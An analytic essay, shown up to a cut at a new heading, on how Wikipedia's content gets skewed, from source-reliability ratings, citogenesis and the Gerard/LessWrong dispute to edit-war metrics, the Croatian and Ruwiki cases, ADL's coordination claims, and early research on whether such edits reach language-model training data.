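Few people take part in some decisions about which sources are reliable. Editors rated the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, "generally unreliable" after three discussions in which about a dozen people gave views. Most offered unsupported opinions, according to tracingwoodgrains, and one cited two articles from the fact-checking site Snopes. The rating applies across the whole encyclopedia.

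The journalist Ashley Rindsberg argues in *How Wikipedia Launders Regime Propaganda* (2024) that the system also favors the left. Rindsberg found that editors rated most large American news organizations generally reliable, along with left-wing magazines such as Jacobin and The Nation. They rated Fox News's political coverage, The Federalist and the New York Post generally unreliable, and deprecated The Daily Caller and Newsmax. By Rindsberg's count, The Wall Street Journal and The Weekly Standard were the only conservative American publications with the top rating. Rindsberg adds that a single editor with strong views on Donald Trump started the list in 2018, and that the community never formally adopted it.

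These facts are awkward for Wikipedia, but Rindsberg's case has weaknesses. Editors have since rated hundreds of publications in open discussions, so the politics of the person who started the page matter less than they did in 2018. Left-wing outlets get low ratings too. Editors deprecated Occupy Democrats in 2018, rate Daily Kos generally unreliable, and give Salon the same middle rating as National Review. Rindsberg also calls deprecation an outright ban, but editors may still cite Occupy Democrats for attributed opinions, according to Wikipedia's perennial sources list.

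An uneven list could result from biased editors, conservative outlets publishing more false stories, or both. Counting ratings cannot separate these explanations. A better test would check a random sample of stories at each rating level to see whether left-leaning and right-leaning outlets make errors equally often. Rindsberg cites an analysis by the researcher David Rozado that found warmer language around the names of left-leaning politicians and news outlets in Wikipedia articles. That supports the broader complaint about tone, but it does not test whether the ratings are right.

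Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia and now one of its best-known critics, wants the site to abolish what he calls "source blacklists". Grokipedia gives some idea of the risk. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* reports a Cornell Tech analysis which found that Grokipedia cited the white nationalist forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia did not cite InfoWars at all. Grokipedia differs from Wikipedia in many other ways, so this is only a rough guide to what Wikipedia would look like without source ratings.

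Strict sourcing can also protect an error. The historian Timothy Messer-Kruse tried to correct Wikipedia's account of the Haymarket affair, a bombing in Chicago in 1886 and the trial that followed. According to Language Log's *Facts and fables*, he based the correction on research in historical documents but cited his own blog, which required a subscription. Editors told him to supply a reliable source, which was reasonable because they could not easily tell a good historian's blog from a crank's. But many earlier historians had repeated the error, so the wrong version already had enough citations to meet the editors' standard.

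### How a claim comes to support itself

Historians who copy each other's mistakes at least start from a published source. In circular sourcing, the original source is Wikipedia.

In February 2009, as the German politician Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg was about to become economics minister, an anonymous user added an invented "Wilhelm" to his long list of first names in the German Wikipedia, without citing a source. Journalists who needed his full name looked it up there, and Bild, Germany's best-selling newspaper, printed the extra name on its front page. Spiegel Online and several other news sites also used it.

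Some Wikipedia editors then questioned the name and asked for evidence, and others pointed to Spiegel Online. The invented name now had a citation that met the site's rules, and editors who knew it was false had to argue against a respected news organization. The affair ended within days because the anonymous user explained the joke on BILDblog, which monitors the German press.

Everyone in this chain except the joker behaved more or less normally. The reporters were in a hurry and the fact looked trivial. The editors followed a policy of trusting published sources over their own suspicions. The cartoonist Randall Munroe later named the process "citogenesis", and Wikipedia's volunteers keep a list of known examples.

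The usual way to expose circular sourcing is to find where a claim first appeared. If it first appeared on Wikipedia, without a source, later publications probably copied it from there. This method works for an invented name but works poorly for a label such as "controversial", which a journalist could easily have thought of independently. It also fails if the Wikipedia editor took the claim from an older website that has since disappeared.

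When several newspapers copy a claim from one edit, a language model processes their stories as separate documents, so the agreement between them can look like independent confirmation.

### Judges and scientists

Journalists on a deadline are an obvious risk, but a randomized experiment suggests that Wikipedia also influences people with more time and stricter citation habits. In *Trial by Internet* (2022), Neil Thompson, Brian Flanagan and colleagues studied which precedents Irish judges cite. They had law students write articles on more than 150 Irish Supreme Court decisions that had no Wikipedia article yet, then published a randomly chosen half on the site and held back the rest.

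Later judgments cited the decisions with a published article over 20% more often than those without one. The cases that received articles were chosen at random, so the difference cannot come from writers choosing more important cases. The increase came mainly from the High Court and was largely absent in the appeal courts. The wording of some judgments also resembled the new articles, which suggests that judges or their assistants had used the articles' text as well as the list of cases.

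The students wrote careful articles, so the experiment does not show that judges would have accepted false ones. But a judge who finds a precedent on Wikipedia cites only the precedent, so the judgment does not show how the judge found it. A biased Wikipedia article about a person could likewise influence a newspaper profile without being cited.

Respectable sources can also build up a weak claim without Wikipedia. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced through the medical literature the claim that beta amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also damages the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis. He collected 242 papers that addressed the claim and mapped the 675 citations among them.

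Ten of the papers contained early experimental data on the question. Four supported the claim and six weakened or contradicted it, but the four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to these ten. Review articles and other papers with no data of their own then multiplied the supportive citations. Some authors stated the claim as fact and cited a paper that had offered it only as a hypothesis.

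Greenberg's figures show that many citations can rest on very little evidence, but they don't show how common such distortion is, because he studied only one claim, in his own field. A Wikipedia editor who cited one of those review articles would have fully satisfied the verifiability policy. If a model had been trained on the papers, its training data would have contained the claim far more often than the evidence against it.

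### The LessWrong and Scott Alexander articles

The zu Guttenberg joke lasted a few days. The most detailed allegation that someone used similar methods for years is against Gerard, the administrator who removed so many citations. The allegation involves LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence founded in 2009 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. It also involves Scott Alexander, the pen name of a psychiatrist who was one of the forum's most popular writers before he started the blog Slate Star Codex.

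Gerard commented regularly on LessWrong until 2014 and then became a persistent critic of it, including on RationalWiki, a site that debunks and often mocks what its editors see as crank ideas. In the 2024 essay, tracingwoodgrains accuses Gerard of pursuing a grudge through Wikipedia. The author has friends in the LessWrong community, admits not being neutral, and posted the essay on LessWrong. Gerard declined to comment, replying, "I can't see this as any sort of productive use of my time, sorry."

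#### From notes to a citation

The first allegation concerns neoreaction, an antidemocratic movement that formed around the blogger Curtis Yarvin. According to tracingwoodgrains, Gerard began adding references to LessWrong to RationalWiki's article on neoreaction in 2014. Elizabeth Sandifer, a friend of Gerard's, then published *Neoreaction: A Basilisk*, a book of essays that discussed both Yarvin and Yudkowsky. In September 2016 Adam Riggio reviewed it for an academic website. Gerard cited the review in Wikipedia's LessWrong article as a source for the forum's connection with neoreaction.

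Most of these steps left public records. Wikipedia's revision history contains the edits. In the book's acknowledgments, Sandifer thanks Gerard for pointing out sources, and the text cites RationalWiki. In May 2016 Gerard said he had spent six months helping with the book's research, editing and publicity. Together, these records would show that an editor used a review of a book he had worked on as a source about a forum he had criticized for years.

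The connection between the book and the review is weaker. Tracingwoodgrains writes that "they got another friend to review the book", but later calls Riggio a friend of a friend. The piece offers no evidence that anybody arranged the review, and Riggio may simply have found the book interesting. There is also no proof that the review's remarks about LessWrong came from Gerard's notes. Sandifer or Riggio could have reached the same view by reading the forum.

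The claim also had an older source, a TechCrunch article that mentioned in one sentence that neoreactionaries occasionally turned up on LessWrong, as they did on Hacker News. Since tracingwoodgrains accepts that this was accurate, the dispute is mainly about emphasis. The critics think a passing contact between two groups became one of the main things readers learned about the forum.

Gerard had added a survey in which fewer than 2% of LessWrong's users called themselves neoreactionaries. By tracingwoodgrains's account, he later questioned its reliability, gave neoreaction its own section and removed the survey. He also cited a Breitbart article and one in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, a respected German newspaper. The blogger guesses that the German article drew on something Gerard had written. The newspaper replied that two editors and a proofreader had checked the text, but that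 the notes for the seven-year-old article no longer existed, so nobody can now test the guess.

In 2019 another editor deleted the neoreaction section, arguing that its sources had taken their material from RationalWiki or from earlier versions of the Wikipedia article. Gerard asked for proof, and the section stayed. His request was fair but very hard to meet, because journalists seldom say which websites they read for background.

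One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay also appeared, thought it understated the connection between rationalists, as LessWrong's community calls itself, and neoreactionaries by treating them as separate groups. The commenter pointed to Manifest, a conference that many rationalists attend, and to a party that Yarvin held afterwards. Those events came years after the edits, so they are weak evidence of a connection in 2016. But the essay does describe an earlier connection through a former employee of Yudkowsky's AI institute who became a neoreactionary writer. He told tracingwoodgrains that he had hidden his politics from colleagues, and that other rationalists were not interested when he later tried to persuade them.

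The survey does not settle the matter either. If 1% of a large forum's users were neoreactionaries, they could be a marginal group there and the forum could still be an important meeting place for them, so both sides could cite true facts for very different summaries.

By November 2026 the article cited Riggio's review for a different claim, that Yudkowsky rejects neoreaction. It cited a magazine article from June 2016, three months before the review appeared, for the claim that LessWrong attracted neoreactionaries. Editors had also restored the survey result, in which 28 of 3,060 respondents identified as neoreactionary, and cited a 2020 academic book for it. The claim about LessWrong, at least in its current form, does not depend on the chain that tracingwoodgrains describes, though the magazine's writer could have read RationalWiki too.

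#### The New York Times article and the ban

The second allegation concerns Alexander, who took Slate Star Codex offline in June 2020. He said he did so because the New York Times reporter Cade Metz planned to publish his full name in an article about the blog, which could endanger him and interfere with his work with patients. According to tracingwoodgrains, Gerard then became the most active editor of Wikipedia's article on Alexander and repeatedly added an academic paper that Alexander had published under his full name. The edits are on record. Tracingwoodgrains infers that they were meant to get around Wikipedia's preference for leaving out names that people want to keep private.

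Alexander later revealed his real name himself, about three weeks before the newspaper published its article in February 2021. Gerard then wrote online, "i sent Metz SO MUCH material for that NYT SlateStarCodex article". He added that he could see traces of it in the text, though the newspaper had toned it down. He also said he had encouraged Metz to use Alexander's real name.

Gerard's own words are good evidence that he sent material but poor evidence of how much it changed the article, since sources often overestimate their influence and Metz had other people to talk to. Critics often brief reporters, who can check what they are told. The problem for Wikipedia was that Gerard then helped decide how it would use the article. When another editor listed critical responses to the article, including pieces in The Hill and Reason, Gerard answered that none came from reliable sources. Yet by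 the time of the 2024 essay, Reason had a "generally reliable" rating.

Other editors then proposed banning Gerard from the subject, citing the living-persons policy's rule about significant disputes. Gerard denied having a conflict of interest, called the claim "bizarre" and asked for evidence from his Wikipedia edits. Some editors defended him, and one argued that sanctions exist to prevent harm, not to punish. According to tracingwoodgrains, the ban passed after a previously uninvolved administrator wrote a furious comment criticizing the community for doing nothing.

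This kind of ban means the community thought Gerard was too involved to edit about Alexander. It does not show that his edits were false, that he broke any rule by speaking to a reporter, or that anyone manufactured the sources in the LessWrong article.

The essay's weakest part is its explanation of Gerard's motives, which it describes as disappointment with how the internet had changed and a feeling of betrayal by Wikipedia. Several readers on LessWrong praised the research but said the evidence did not support this explanation. One pointed out that the cause could have been an event in Gerard's life that no archive of comments would reveal. The author replied that the essay labels such passages as personal impressions. Gerard may also have sincerely believed that he was defending Wikipedia against a fringe movement, as he said in several of the disputes.

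## What edit histories show about concentration, edit wars and capture

Tracingwoodgrains reconstructed the LessWrong dispute by reading through one editor's contributions. Researchers can also use revision histories to count who wrote what across millions of articles. These counts can show that a small group dominates an article or a whole language edition, but not whether that group wrote fairly. Different ways of counting also give very different results.

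### How many people write Wikipedia

In 2007 two research teams reached seemingly opposite conclusions. *Power of the Few vs. Wisdom of the Crowd*, by Aniket Kittur and colleagues, found that administrators' share of edits fell from about half in Wikipedia's first years to about a tenth by 2006, because so many occasional editors had joined. Administrators' share of changed words fell similarly, which suggested that occasional editors were taking over from them.

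In *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, Reid Priedhorsky and colleagues measured whose words people read by crediting an editor each time someone viewed a page containing a word the editor had written. By this count, the most active tenth of editors supplied 86% of what readers saw. The top 0.1%, about 4,200 people, supplied 44%, and their share was growing.

Both results can be true, because Kittur's team followed administrators, while Priedhorsky's ranked editors by activity, and many very active editors never become administrators. Occasional editors are also more likely to fix a comma or add a sentence that somebody soon removes. Such edits raise occasional editors' share of the edit count but hardly affect what people read.

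In *Structural Differentiation in Social Media* (2017), Sorin Matei and Brian Britt studied nearly 250 million edits from Wikipedia's first decade. They measured how much text each edit changed and attributed about 77% of the work to 1% of editors, though the membership of that 1% kept changing.

Researchers can learn little about any one biography from site-wide figures. To study one, they need to know who wrote each surviving word. In 2017 Fabian Flöck, Kenan Erdogan and Maribel Acosta released TokTrack, a dataset that records which edit added each word of the English Wikipedia and which later edits deleted or restored it.

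An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. An article is ten months old and gets 1,000 views a month. For the first eight months it had 1,300 words, none of them by an editor called Ruth. Ruth then deleted 700 of those words and added 900 new ones. Ruth has now written 900 of the article's 1,500 words but made 20 of its 200 edits.

| What a researcher counts | Ruth's share | What the share describes |
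|---|---|---|
| Edits | 10% | How often Ruth worked on the page |
| Words in the current article | 60% | What a new reader, or a chatbot that fetches the page, gets from Ruth |
| Words multiplied by views so far | 13% | What readers have seen over the ten months |

The last figure comes from multiplying Ruth's 900 words by the 2,000 views since the rewrite, which gives 1.8 million. The other editors' words had 11.6 million views, from 1,300 words over the first 8,000 views and 600 words over the last 2,000. Ruth's words would make up about the same share of the text if a model were trained on all ten monthly snapshots, since only two contain them. They make up 60% of the text a chatbot gets when it reads the live page.

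None of these measures counts the 700 words Ruth deleted. Someone who only deletes has written 0% of an article, however much the deletions changed it. The sockpuppet that cut the "Evaluation" section from AGRA's page would barely register as an author.

One volunteer often writes nearly all of a short biography because nobody else is interested, and most such volunteers have no grudge against the subject. A single editor's share of, say, 60% is suspicious only if it is unusual for pages of that length and popularity and the text is slanted.

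### Measuring an edit war

Concentration figures don't show whether anyone objected to the edits. In *Dynamics of Conflicts in Wikipedia* (2012), Taha Yasseri and colleagues scored how controversial an article is by counting mutual reverts, in which two editors have each undone the other's work. They excluded other reverts because most reverts just remove vandalism, and they gave more weight to fights between editors with more experience of the article.

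The score for an article is

M = E × the sum of min(Nᵢ, Nⱼ)

Here Nᵢ and Nⱼ are the numbers of edits that two mutually reverting editors have made to the article, and "min" means the smaller of the two. The sum includes every such pair except the one with the highest weight, which the researchers left out so that a feud between two people would not dominate. E is the number of editors who took part in mutual reverts.

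Suppose four people edit a politician's article. Ana has made 200 edits to it, Ben 120, Cal 40 and Dee 3. Ana and Ben have reverted each other's edits, and so have Ana and Cal, and Cal and Dee.

| Pair | Smaller number of edits | Counts toward M? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 120 | No, because it is the highest |
| Ana and Cal | 40 | Yes |
| Cal and Dee | 3 | Yes |

The remaining weights add up to 43, and four editors took part, so M is 4 × 43 = 172. Yasseri and colleagues considered an article seriously controversial if it scored about 1,000 or more. Well under 1% of English articles did. They also found that a few editors do most of the fighting. Some disputes ended in lasting agreement, others kept recurring, and a small number never settled.

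The score works less well on covert campaigns. If Cal split the same 40 edits equally among four sockpuppets, each fighting Ana, and Dee fought one of them, the weights would still add up to 43. But M would rise to 301 because seven accounts would now be involved, even though the same four people were arguing. The grudge edit to Odile Farrant's biography would score zero, because only two editors reverted each other there and the formula drops the top pair.

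A low score can therefore mean that the editors agree, that nobody is watching the article, or that one side has driven the other away. These are very different situations for the person the article describes.

### Why a mixed group may write a better article

In *The wisdom of polarized crowds* (2019), Feng Shi and colleagues found evidence that fought-over articles are not worse than others. They estimated editors' politics from whether they mostly worked on articles about conservative or liberal subjects. They compared the political mix of editors on each article with the article's quality, as predicted by software trained on Wikipedia's own quality ratings.

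Articles by a balanced mix of committed editors from both sides scored higher than articles by one-sided groups or groups of moderates. The pattern was clearest for political articles but also appeared for social issues and even science. On the talk pages, the mixed groups debated longer and appealed to Wikipedia's policies more often. Presumably each side forces the other to find better sources.

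The study was observational, and a subject that many people care about may attract both a wider range of editors and more work. The software also grades articles on features such as length, structure and citations, so a thorough article with a consistent slant would get a high grade. And people sometimes edit articles about movements they oppose, in which case the data would put them on the wrong side. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a high M as a sign of a bad article. An auditor looking for slanted biographies may do better to search for pages where one faction has worked undisturbed for years.

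### When administrators take over an edition

Editors in a dispute can usually appeal to administrators, but on the Croatian Wikipedia a small group of administrators controlled the site from at least 2011 to 2020 and gave it a far-right slant, including disinformation. Editors who objected had their work reverted and their accounts blocked. Zarine Kharazian, Kate Starbird and Benjamin Mako Hill studied the case in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2024). A 2021 assessment by the Wikimedia Foundation found that the group had played down the crimes of the Ustasha, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War.

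Wikipedia has separate Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian editions, whose speakers can largely understand each other, and a joint Serbo-Croatian edition. The editions are useful to compare because they started at around the same time and faced similar nationalist pressure. Kharazian and colleagues interviewed people from these communities and others who worked across Wikimedia projects, and asked why a small group took over the Croatian edition while the Serbian one largely avoided this.

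Their explanation combines three conditions. The Croatian edition was a valuable target because nationalists saw it as the encyclopedia of the Croatian nation. Its early administrators were slow to appoint others. Its members also relied on personal relationships instead of written procedures, so an editor treated unfairly by an administrator had no rule or independent body to turn to. The Serbian edition was a valuable target too, but it had appointed more administrators early on and developed more formal rules.

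This account is plausible, though it rests on a handful of editions and on people's memories of events from years earlier. It resembles what Steinsson described on the English Wikipedia, where editors who lost early disputes left, which made the next dispute easier for the other side to win. The Croatian administrators, however, could speed up the process by blocking people.

A captured edition might not look bad in the statistics. Once the dissenters are gone, mutual reverts become rare, so M falls. An outside researcher would learn more from the block log, which publicly records whom administrators have blocked and their stated reasons, and from how the edition chooses and removes administrators.

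In March 2026 the World Jewish Congress alleged that some senior administrators of the Arabic Wikipedia had rejected neutrality as a "Western concept" and blocked editors who tried to introduce neutral language. If the allegation is accurate, the case resembles the Croatian one. Slanted articles alone would be weaker evidence of capture, because they may only show that most volunteers share an outlook. The Hebrew edition has faced similar criticism. Its editors renamed the article on the Israeli occupation of the West Bank in 2021, replacing "occupation" with "rule". The historian Shira Klein has said that the Hebrew edition's coverage of the Gaza war is distorted compared with the English edition's.

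### A copy of Wikipedia altered to fit Russian law

Wikipedia's license lets anyone who can't win control of an edition copy it instead. In June 2023 Vladimir Medeyko, a former director of Wikimedia Russia, launched Ruwiki, a copy (or "fork") of the Russian Wikipedia. Ruwiki's editors change the articles to comply with Russian law.

Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, compared more than 1.9 million articles in Russian Wikipedia and its fork, Ruwiki. They matched each Ruwiki page to the Wikipedia version it was copied from, so they could separate changes by Ruwiki's editors from later edits on Wikipedia. By September 2023, Ruwiki's editors had altered 33,664 articles, or 1.75%. Another 0.92% were missing or inaccessible.

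Ruwiki's editors evidently concentrated on articles that people read and argue about. The altered articles made up a much larger share of the Russian Wikipedia's page views, about 14.2%, than of its articles. Those with changes to their text, not just to formatting, tags or references, were 0.96% of all articles but drew 9.6% of views, ten times the average per article. Wikipedia's editors had also reverted each other almost twice as often on the altered pages as on the ones Ruwiki left alone.

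About 44% of the changes concerned the war in Ukraine. Editors listed occupied places under Russia instead of Ukraine, replacing "Donetsk Oblast" with "Donetsk People's Republic". They removed words such as "invasion" and "war", and took 1,412 pages out of the category for people under sanctions over the conflict. Someone who reads only the fork may never learn that these people are under sanctions, even if everything on their pages is true.

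Many other changes were routine. One automatic edit removed a notice that advised editors to be careful, and others added age warnings to pages about adult films. The breakdown by type is also approximate. Trokhymovych and colleagues used a small OpenAI model to summarize each change, name the groups and check whether each change fitted its group. After corrections the fit was 92%, but that partly measures the model's consistency with its own output.

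The timing of the edits suggests that some of Ruwiki's editors were paid. In August 2023, about 53% of edits on Ruwiki came on weekdays between 8:00 and 17:00 UTC, compared with 40% on the Russian Wikipedia, and Ruwiki's activity dropped sharply at weekends. Trokhymovych and colleagues describe these as office hours, but in Moscow they run from 11:00 to 20:00, which is rather late for a working day, so the weekend drop is stronger evidence of paid editing. The researchers also note that the Russian Wikipedia's volunteers may live in more time zones, which would spread their edits more evenly.

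Ruwiki is an unusually clear case because its founder, Medeyko, announced the policy and the original articles are available for comparison. He has also said that Ruwiki's text will be used to train language models. Any developer who collects Russian text from the web could pick up the altered articles alongside the originals.

### Rules and bans on the Israeli–Palestinian pages

Capture is harder to judge in Wikipedia's articles on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, because each side accuses the other of it and there is no undisputed original version to compare the articles with.

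Supporters of both Israel and the Palestinians have organized campaigns to edit Wikipedia. In 2008 The Electronic Intifada, a pro-Palestinian website, published leaked emails from a campaign linked to CAMERA, a pro-Israel media watchdog. According to the emails, supporters should edit unrelated articles until the community elected them administrators, then use their powers in the dispute. CAMERA said it had wanted to encourage accurate editing. Wikipedia banned at least five editors. In 2024 Jewish Insider reported that members of Tech for Palestine, a pro-Palestinian coalition, had used the chat service Discord to list pages and organize changes to them.

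Wikipedia polices articles about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict more strictly than almost any other subject. The articles are under extended confirmed protection, which limits editing to established accounts, and editors may make only one revert a day. In December 2024 the Arbitration Committee banned two pro-Palestinian editors indefinitely and restricted three others for canvassing, or recruiting people to a discussion to influence its outcome. Earlier that year it had banned three editors over a pro-Israel campaign. In January 2025 it barred eight editors from the topic, six of them broadly pro-Palestinian and two pro-Israel.

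The committee also created a "balanced editing restriction", under which an editor may devote no more than a third of their edits to the conflict. This limits concentration directly, and the committee can impose it on someone who has broken no other rule. But it limits the number of edits, not the amount of text, so it would restrain someone who makes many small reverts more than someone who rewrites whole sections.

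### ADL's thirty editors

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that fights antisemitism and supports Israel, welcomed the January bans. It said Wikipedia must now undo the harm that "rogue but prolific editors" had caused. The ADL had its own stake in the matter, because Wikipedia's editors had rated it generally unreliable on the conflict in June 2024. The ADL called that decision part of a campaign to delegitimize it.

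Two months after the bans, ADL's *Editing for Hate* alleged that at least 30 editors had coordinated for years to downplay Palestinian violence and antisemitism and to emphasize criticism of Israel. In one of the many edits it cited, an editor on October 19, 2023 moved the sentence about governments that designate Hamas a terrorist group from near the top of the article on Hamas to the end of the introduction's fourth paragraph. Like the edits about Qatar, this left the fact in place but made it easier to miss. Whether the move was unfair depends on how much prominence the fact deserves, which can't be determined by counting edits.

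ADL relied mainly on statistics for its separate claim that the 30 editors coordinated. It compared them with the 30 most active editors of the page on the Gaza war, and with two groups less connected to the subject.

| | ADL's 30 editors | Gaza war page editors |
|---|---|---|
| Edits within an hour of each other on the same page, over ten years | 71,855 | 45,925 |
| Messages in which members mentioned each other, over one year | 1,012 | 234 |
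| Average agreement when voting on the same article | 90% | 68% |

ADL found the 30 editors by looking for people whose changes to pages about Israel, Jews or Palestinians came unusually close together. It then cited the short gaps between their edits, a tenth as long as in the Gaza war group, as evidence of coordination. But editors selected this way would have shorter gaps whether or not they coordinated.

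The counts of near-simultaneous edits also depend heavily on how active people are. If two strangers each make 10 edits to a page at random times over 1,000 hours, their edits will fall within an hour of each other 0.2 times on average. Doubling their edits to 20 each quadruples that average to 0.8. ADL reports that the 30 editors it suspects made at least twice as many edits as the comparison groups. Yet they had only 56% more edits close together than the Gaza war editors, whom ADL regards as acting genuinely. Relative to their total activity, the suspected editors made edits close together less often than the Gaza war editors did.

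People also edit at the same time because news has broken, or because Wikipedia has alerted them to a change on a page they follow. Opponents in an edit war undo each other's work within very short gaps too, so a measure that uses only the time between edits will classify them as a team.

ADL's message counts have a similar problem because they cover public talk-page discussion, which Wikipedia's rules encourage. The rules forbid organizing in private, which leaves no trace on those pages. Busy editors will also mention each other more often, whether they are cooperating, arguing or reporting each other. ADL's figures are inconsistent here too. In its summary, ADL says the group was up to 18 times as active in group communications as comparable editors, but its detailed numbers give a ratio of 168 to 1 for a random sample of very active editors.

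Shared opinions would explain the voting figures without any coordination. If editors vote independently and each takes the same side 80% of the time, any two of them will agree in 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2). If each takes that side 95% of the time, they will agree in about 90%. So we would expect a gap between the groups if the Gaza war page attracts people with mixed views and the ADL's 30 editors mostly think alike. A fairer comparison would be with 30 equally committed pro-Israel editors whom nobody suspects of working together.

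ADL also observed that some of the 30 editors edited in blocks of six to eight hours, and asked whether someone was paying them. Its examples were two days from a period of many years, one of them a Sunday. Trokhymovych and colleagues had more evidence for the same inference about Ruwiki, with a full month of edits and a comparison group, but still treated payment as only one possible explanation.

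The Wikimedia Foundation replied in March 2025 that its preliminary review had found conclusions that ADL's data did not support, and that ADL had not asked it for context. Klein's criticism attracted the most attention. ADL had cited Klein's research on Wikipedia's coverage of the Holocaust, and Klein said that ADL had misrepresented the research and used a faulty method. Klein's co-author, the historian Jan Grabowski, disagreed with the criticism.

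None of this shows whether the 30 editors acted independently. People who coordinate in secret would also vote alike and edit close together, and the committee found serious misconduct by six of the 30.

### Text that outlasts a ban

ADL's *Damage Done* (October 2026) makes a different and in some ways stronger complaint, that Wikipedia punished editors but left their edits in place. This is broadly how the system is meant to work, because the Arbitration Committee judges conduct, not content.

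According to Israel National News' *ADL: Wikipedia fails to fix distortions on Israel, Hamas, and Oct. 7* (2026), ADL examined six major articles, including those on Hamas and Zionism, and found that 91% of one banned editor's work was still in the live text. This is a percentage of the editor's own contributions, so it doesn't show how much of the articles the editor wrote. If the editor had contributed 1,000 words to an article that now has 15,000, the surviving 910 would make up about 6% of it. Interpreting the 91% also requires knowing how much text by comparable editors in good standing survives on the same pages.

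ADL now names 19 active accounts of concern, eight from the original group and 11 new ones. It found that the 11 newcomers had made the most recent edit on roughly six in ten of the 229 articles that two or more of the 19 had edited. The most recent edit may only have fixed a typo, so it is not "effectively the page's current text", as Israel National News describes it. It is also unclear whether ADL compared the newcomers with every editor of those pages or only with the other eight accounts. If it compared them with every editor, it is striking that 11 people made the last edit on most of the pages. If it compared them only with the other eight, the newcomers would have made about 58% of the last edits by chance, since they are 11 of the 19 accounts.

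ADL also reports that coordinated activity fell by about 95% after its first report, amid pressure from Congress and federal agencies. This could mean that a network disbanded, but if ADL measured the same kind of near-simultaneous editing as before, the departure of most of the original group could also explain nearly all of the decline, whether or not they had ever coordinated. Any count based on pairs of editors falls steeply as people leave. Thirty editors form 435 possible pairs and eight form only 28, a drop of 94%.

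Its examples of how articles changed are stronger evidence than these totals. On October 10, 2023, three days after the Hamas-led attacks, an editor moved most of the material on Hamas's antisemitism, use of human shields and human rights abuses into a separate article called "Criticism of Hamas". The main article was getting nearly a million views a day at the time. Wikipedia's editors often split long articles, and the material remained available. But far fewer people read the second page, so by Priedhorsky's measure a single edit sharply reduced how often readers saw those words.

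### Tech for Palestine's answer

Tech for Palestine's *Israel is Attacking Wikipedia (to manipulate AI)* (November 2026) alleges that 17 publicly known efforts over 20 years have tried to make Wikipedia more favorable to Israel, and that nine of them continue. It also contends that the ADL and its allies in Congress are using allegations of antisemitism to gain influence over Wikipedia, and through it over chatbots.

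Tech for Palestine reaches much the same conclusion about ADL's statistics as the calculations above. It says that ADL chose editors it disliked and then found meaningless correlations among them. ADL says it selected the editors by timing, not opinion, although it also says that it identified the group "based on their edits". Tech for Palestine goes further and calls the collusion "likely fabricated", but a failure to prove coordination does not support that charge.

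Tech for Palestine also argues that ADL has not identified any false claim added to Wikipedia. It quotes Klein, who asked for evidence that editors had repeatedly misrepresented peer-reviewed literature. This is a reasonable challenge to an allegation of disinformation, but a weaker answer to the complaint about selection and emphasis.

Tech for Palestine says that ADL's data links it to only 260 edits over eight months, fewer than one experienced editor may make in a day, and that none were to the core articles about the conflict. That is a tiny number next to the more than one million edits that ADL attributes to the 30 editors it identified. But the number of edits is a poor measure of influence, as Ruth's 20 edits showed, and 260 typo corrections would matter much less than 260 new paragraphs. Private organizing can also break Wikipedia's rules even if it leads to few edits.

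Tech for Palestine counted pro-Israel campaigns and ADL looked for anti-Israel ones, so neither can show which side has affected the articles more. Tech for Palestine itself says the 17 efforts had limited success because of Wikipedia's editorial controls.

### What evidence could show coordination

A randomization test could help show whether suspected editors are coordinating. A researcher could shift each editor's history by a random number of weeks, keeping the times of day and days of the week the same, and count how often the group's edits still fall within an hour of each other. Repeating this thousands of times would show how many such overlaps to expect from the editors' habits alone. To allow for breaking news, the researcher could run the same test on editors with similar interests who are not under suspicion. The researcher could also leave out pairs who were reverting each other.

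Even a clear excess might only mean that the editors follow the same pages or copy each other's public votes. If several of them arrived within minutes at an obscure discussion that nobody had announced on Wikipedia, that would be more revealing and would justify a closer look, especially if they used the same unusual wording. But a post on a public forum could also have sent them there.

The strongest evidence in this dispute has come from the leaked emails of 2008 and the Discord messages of 2024, rather than from Wikipedia's edit histories. Both showed people agreeing in advance on what to change. Investigators can compare these plans with the public edit histories to see who carried them out.

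## Experiments on edited text in training data

Researchers can learn from leaked messages what a group of editors planned, and from edit histories what it did. To find out whether a language model learned anything from the edits, they have to train a model on the edited text or calculate how much training on it would change the model's predictions.

Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, appear to be the first to try this with a real edit campaign. They studied the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a loose coalition of volunteers who add sourced material about animal welfare to articles on restaurant chains, supermarkets, politicians and other subjects. The group's records list 125 edits across 115 pages. According to the paper, the edits are factual and comply with Wikipedia's policies. But they are all meant to make animal welfare more prominent.

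The paper's three experiments support a much narrower claim than its conclusion that these edits have already shaped how the most advanced models handle animal welfare.

### Comparing gradients with TrackStar

Training changes a model's weights a little at a time. For any piece of text, software can calculate a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust each weight so the model predicts that text better. TrackStar, the first of the study's two data attribution methods, compares the gradients of documents with the gradient of a question.

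In a model with only two weights, a question about a supermarket's hens might have the gradient (2, 1), a section on its egg policy (3, 1), and a section on its share price (−1, 3). On a similarity scale where 1 means the gradients point in the same direction, the egg section scores 0.99 against the question and the share-price section scores 0.14. A method like TrackStar ranks the egg section first because training on it would also help the model predict the question.

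Brazilek and colleagues ran TrackStar on Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights. They paired 36 of the group's sections with other sections from the same articles, on topics such as a company's history or store locations. They then ranked all 72 sections for 80 queries about animal welfare and 90 general queries about the same companies and people.

The group's sections filled 68% of the top five places for the welfare queries, where chance would give 50%. For the general queries they filled 52%, which is indistinguishable from chance.

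A section about hens should resemble a question about hens, whoever wrote it. TrackStar can also rank text that a model has never seen, so the 68% does not show that Llama had learned from the edits. The general queries were about things like store numbers and company history, which the control sections covered, so the control sections should have ranked clearly higher. They only tied, which suggests that the ranking is a rather imprecise measure even of topic.

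### Estimating a document's absence with MAGIC

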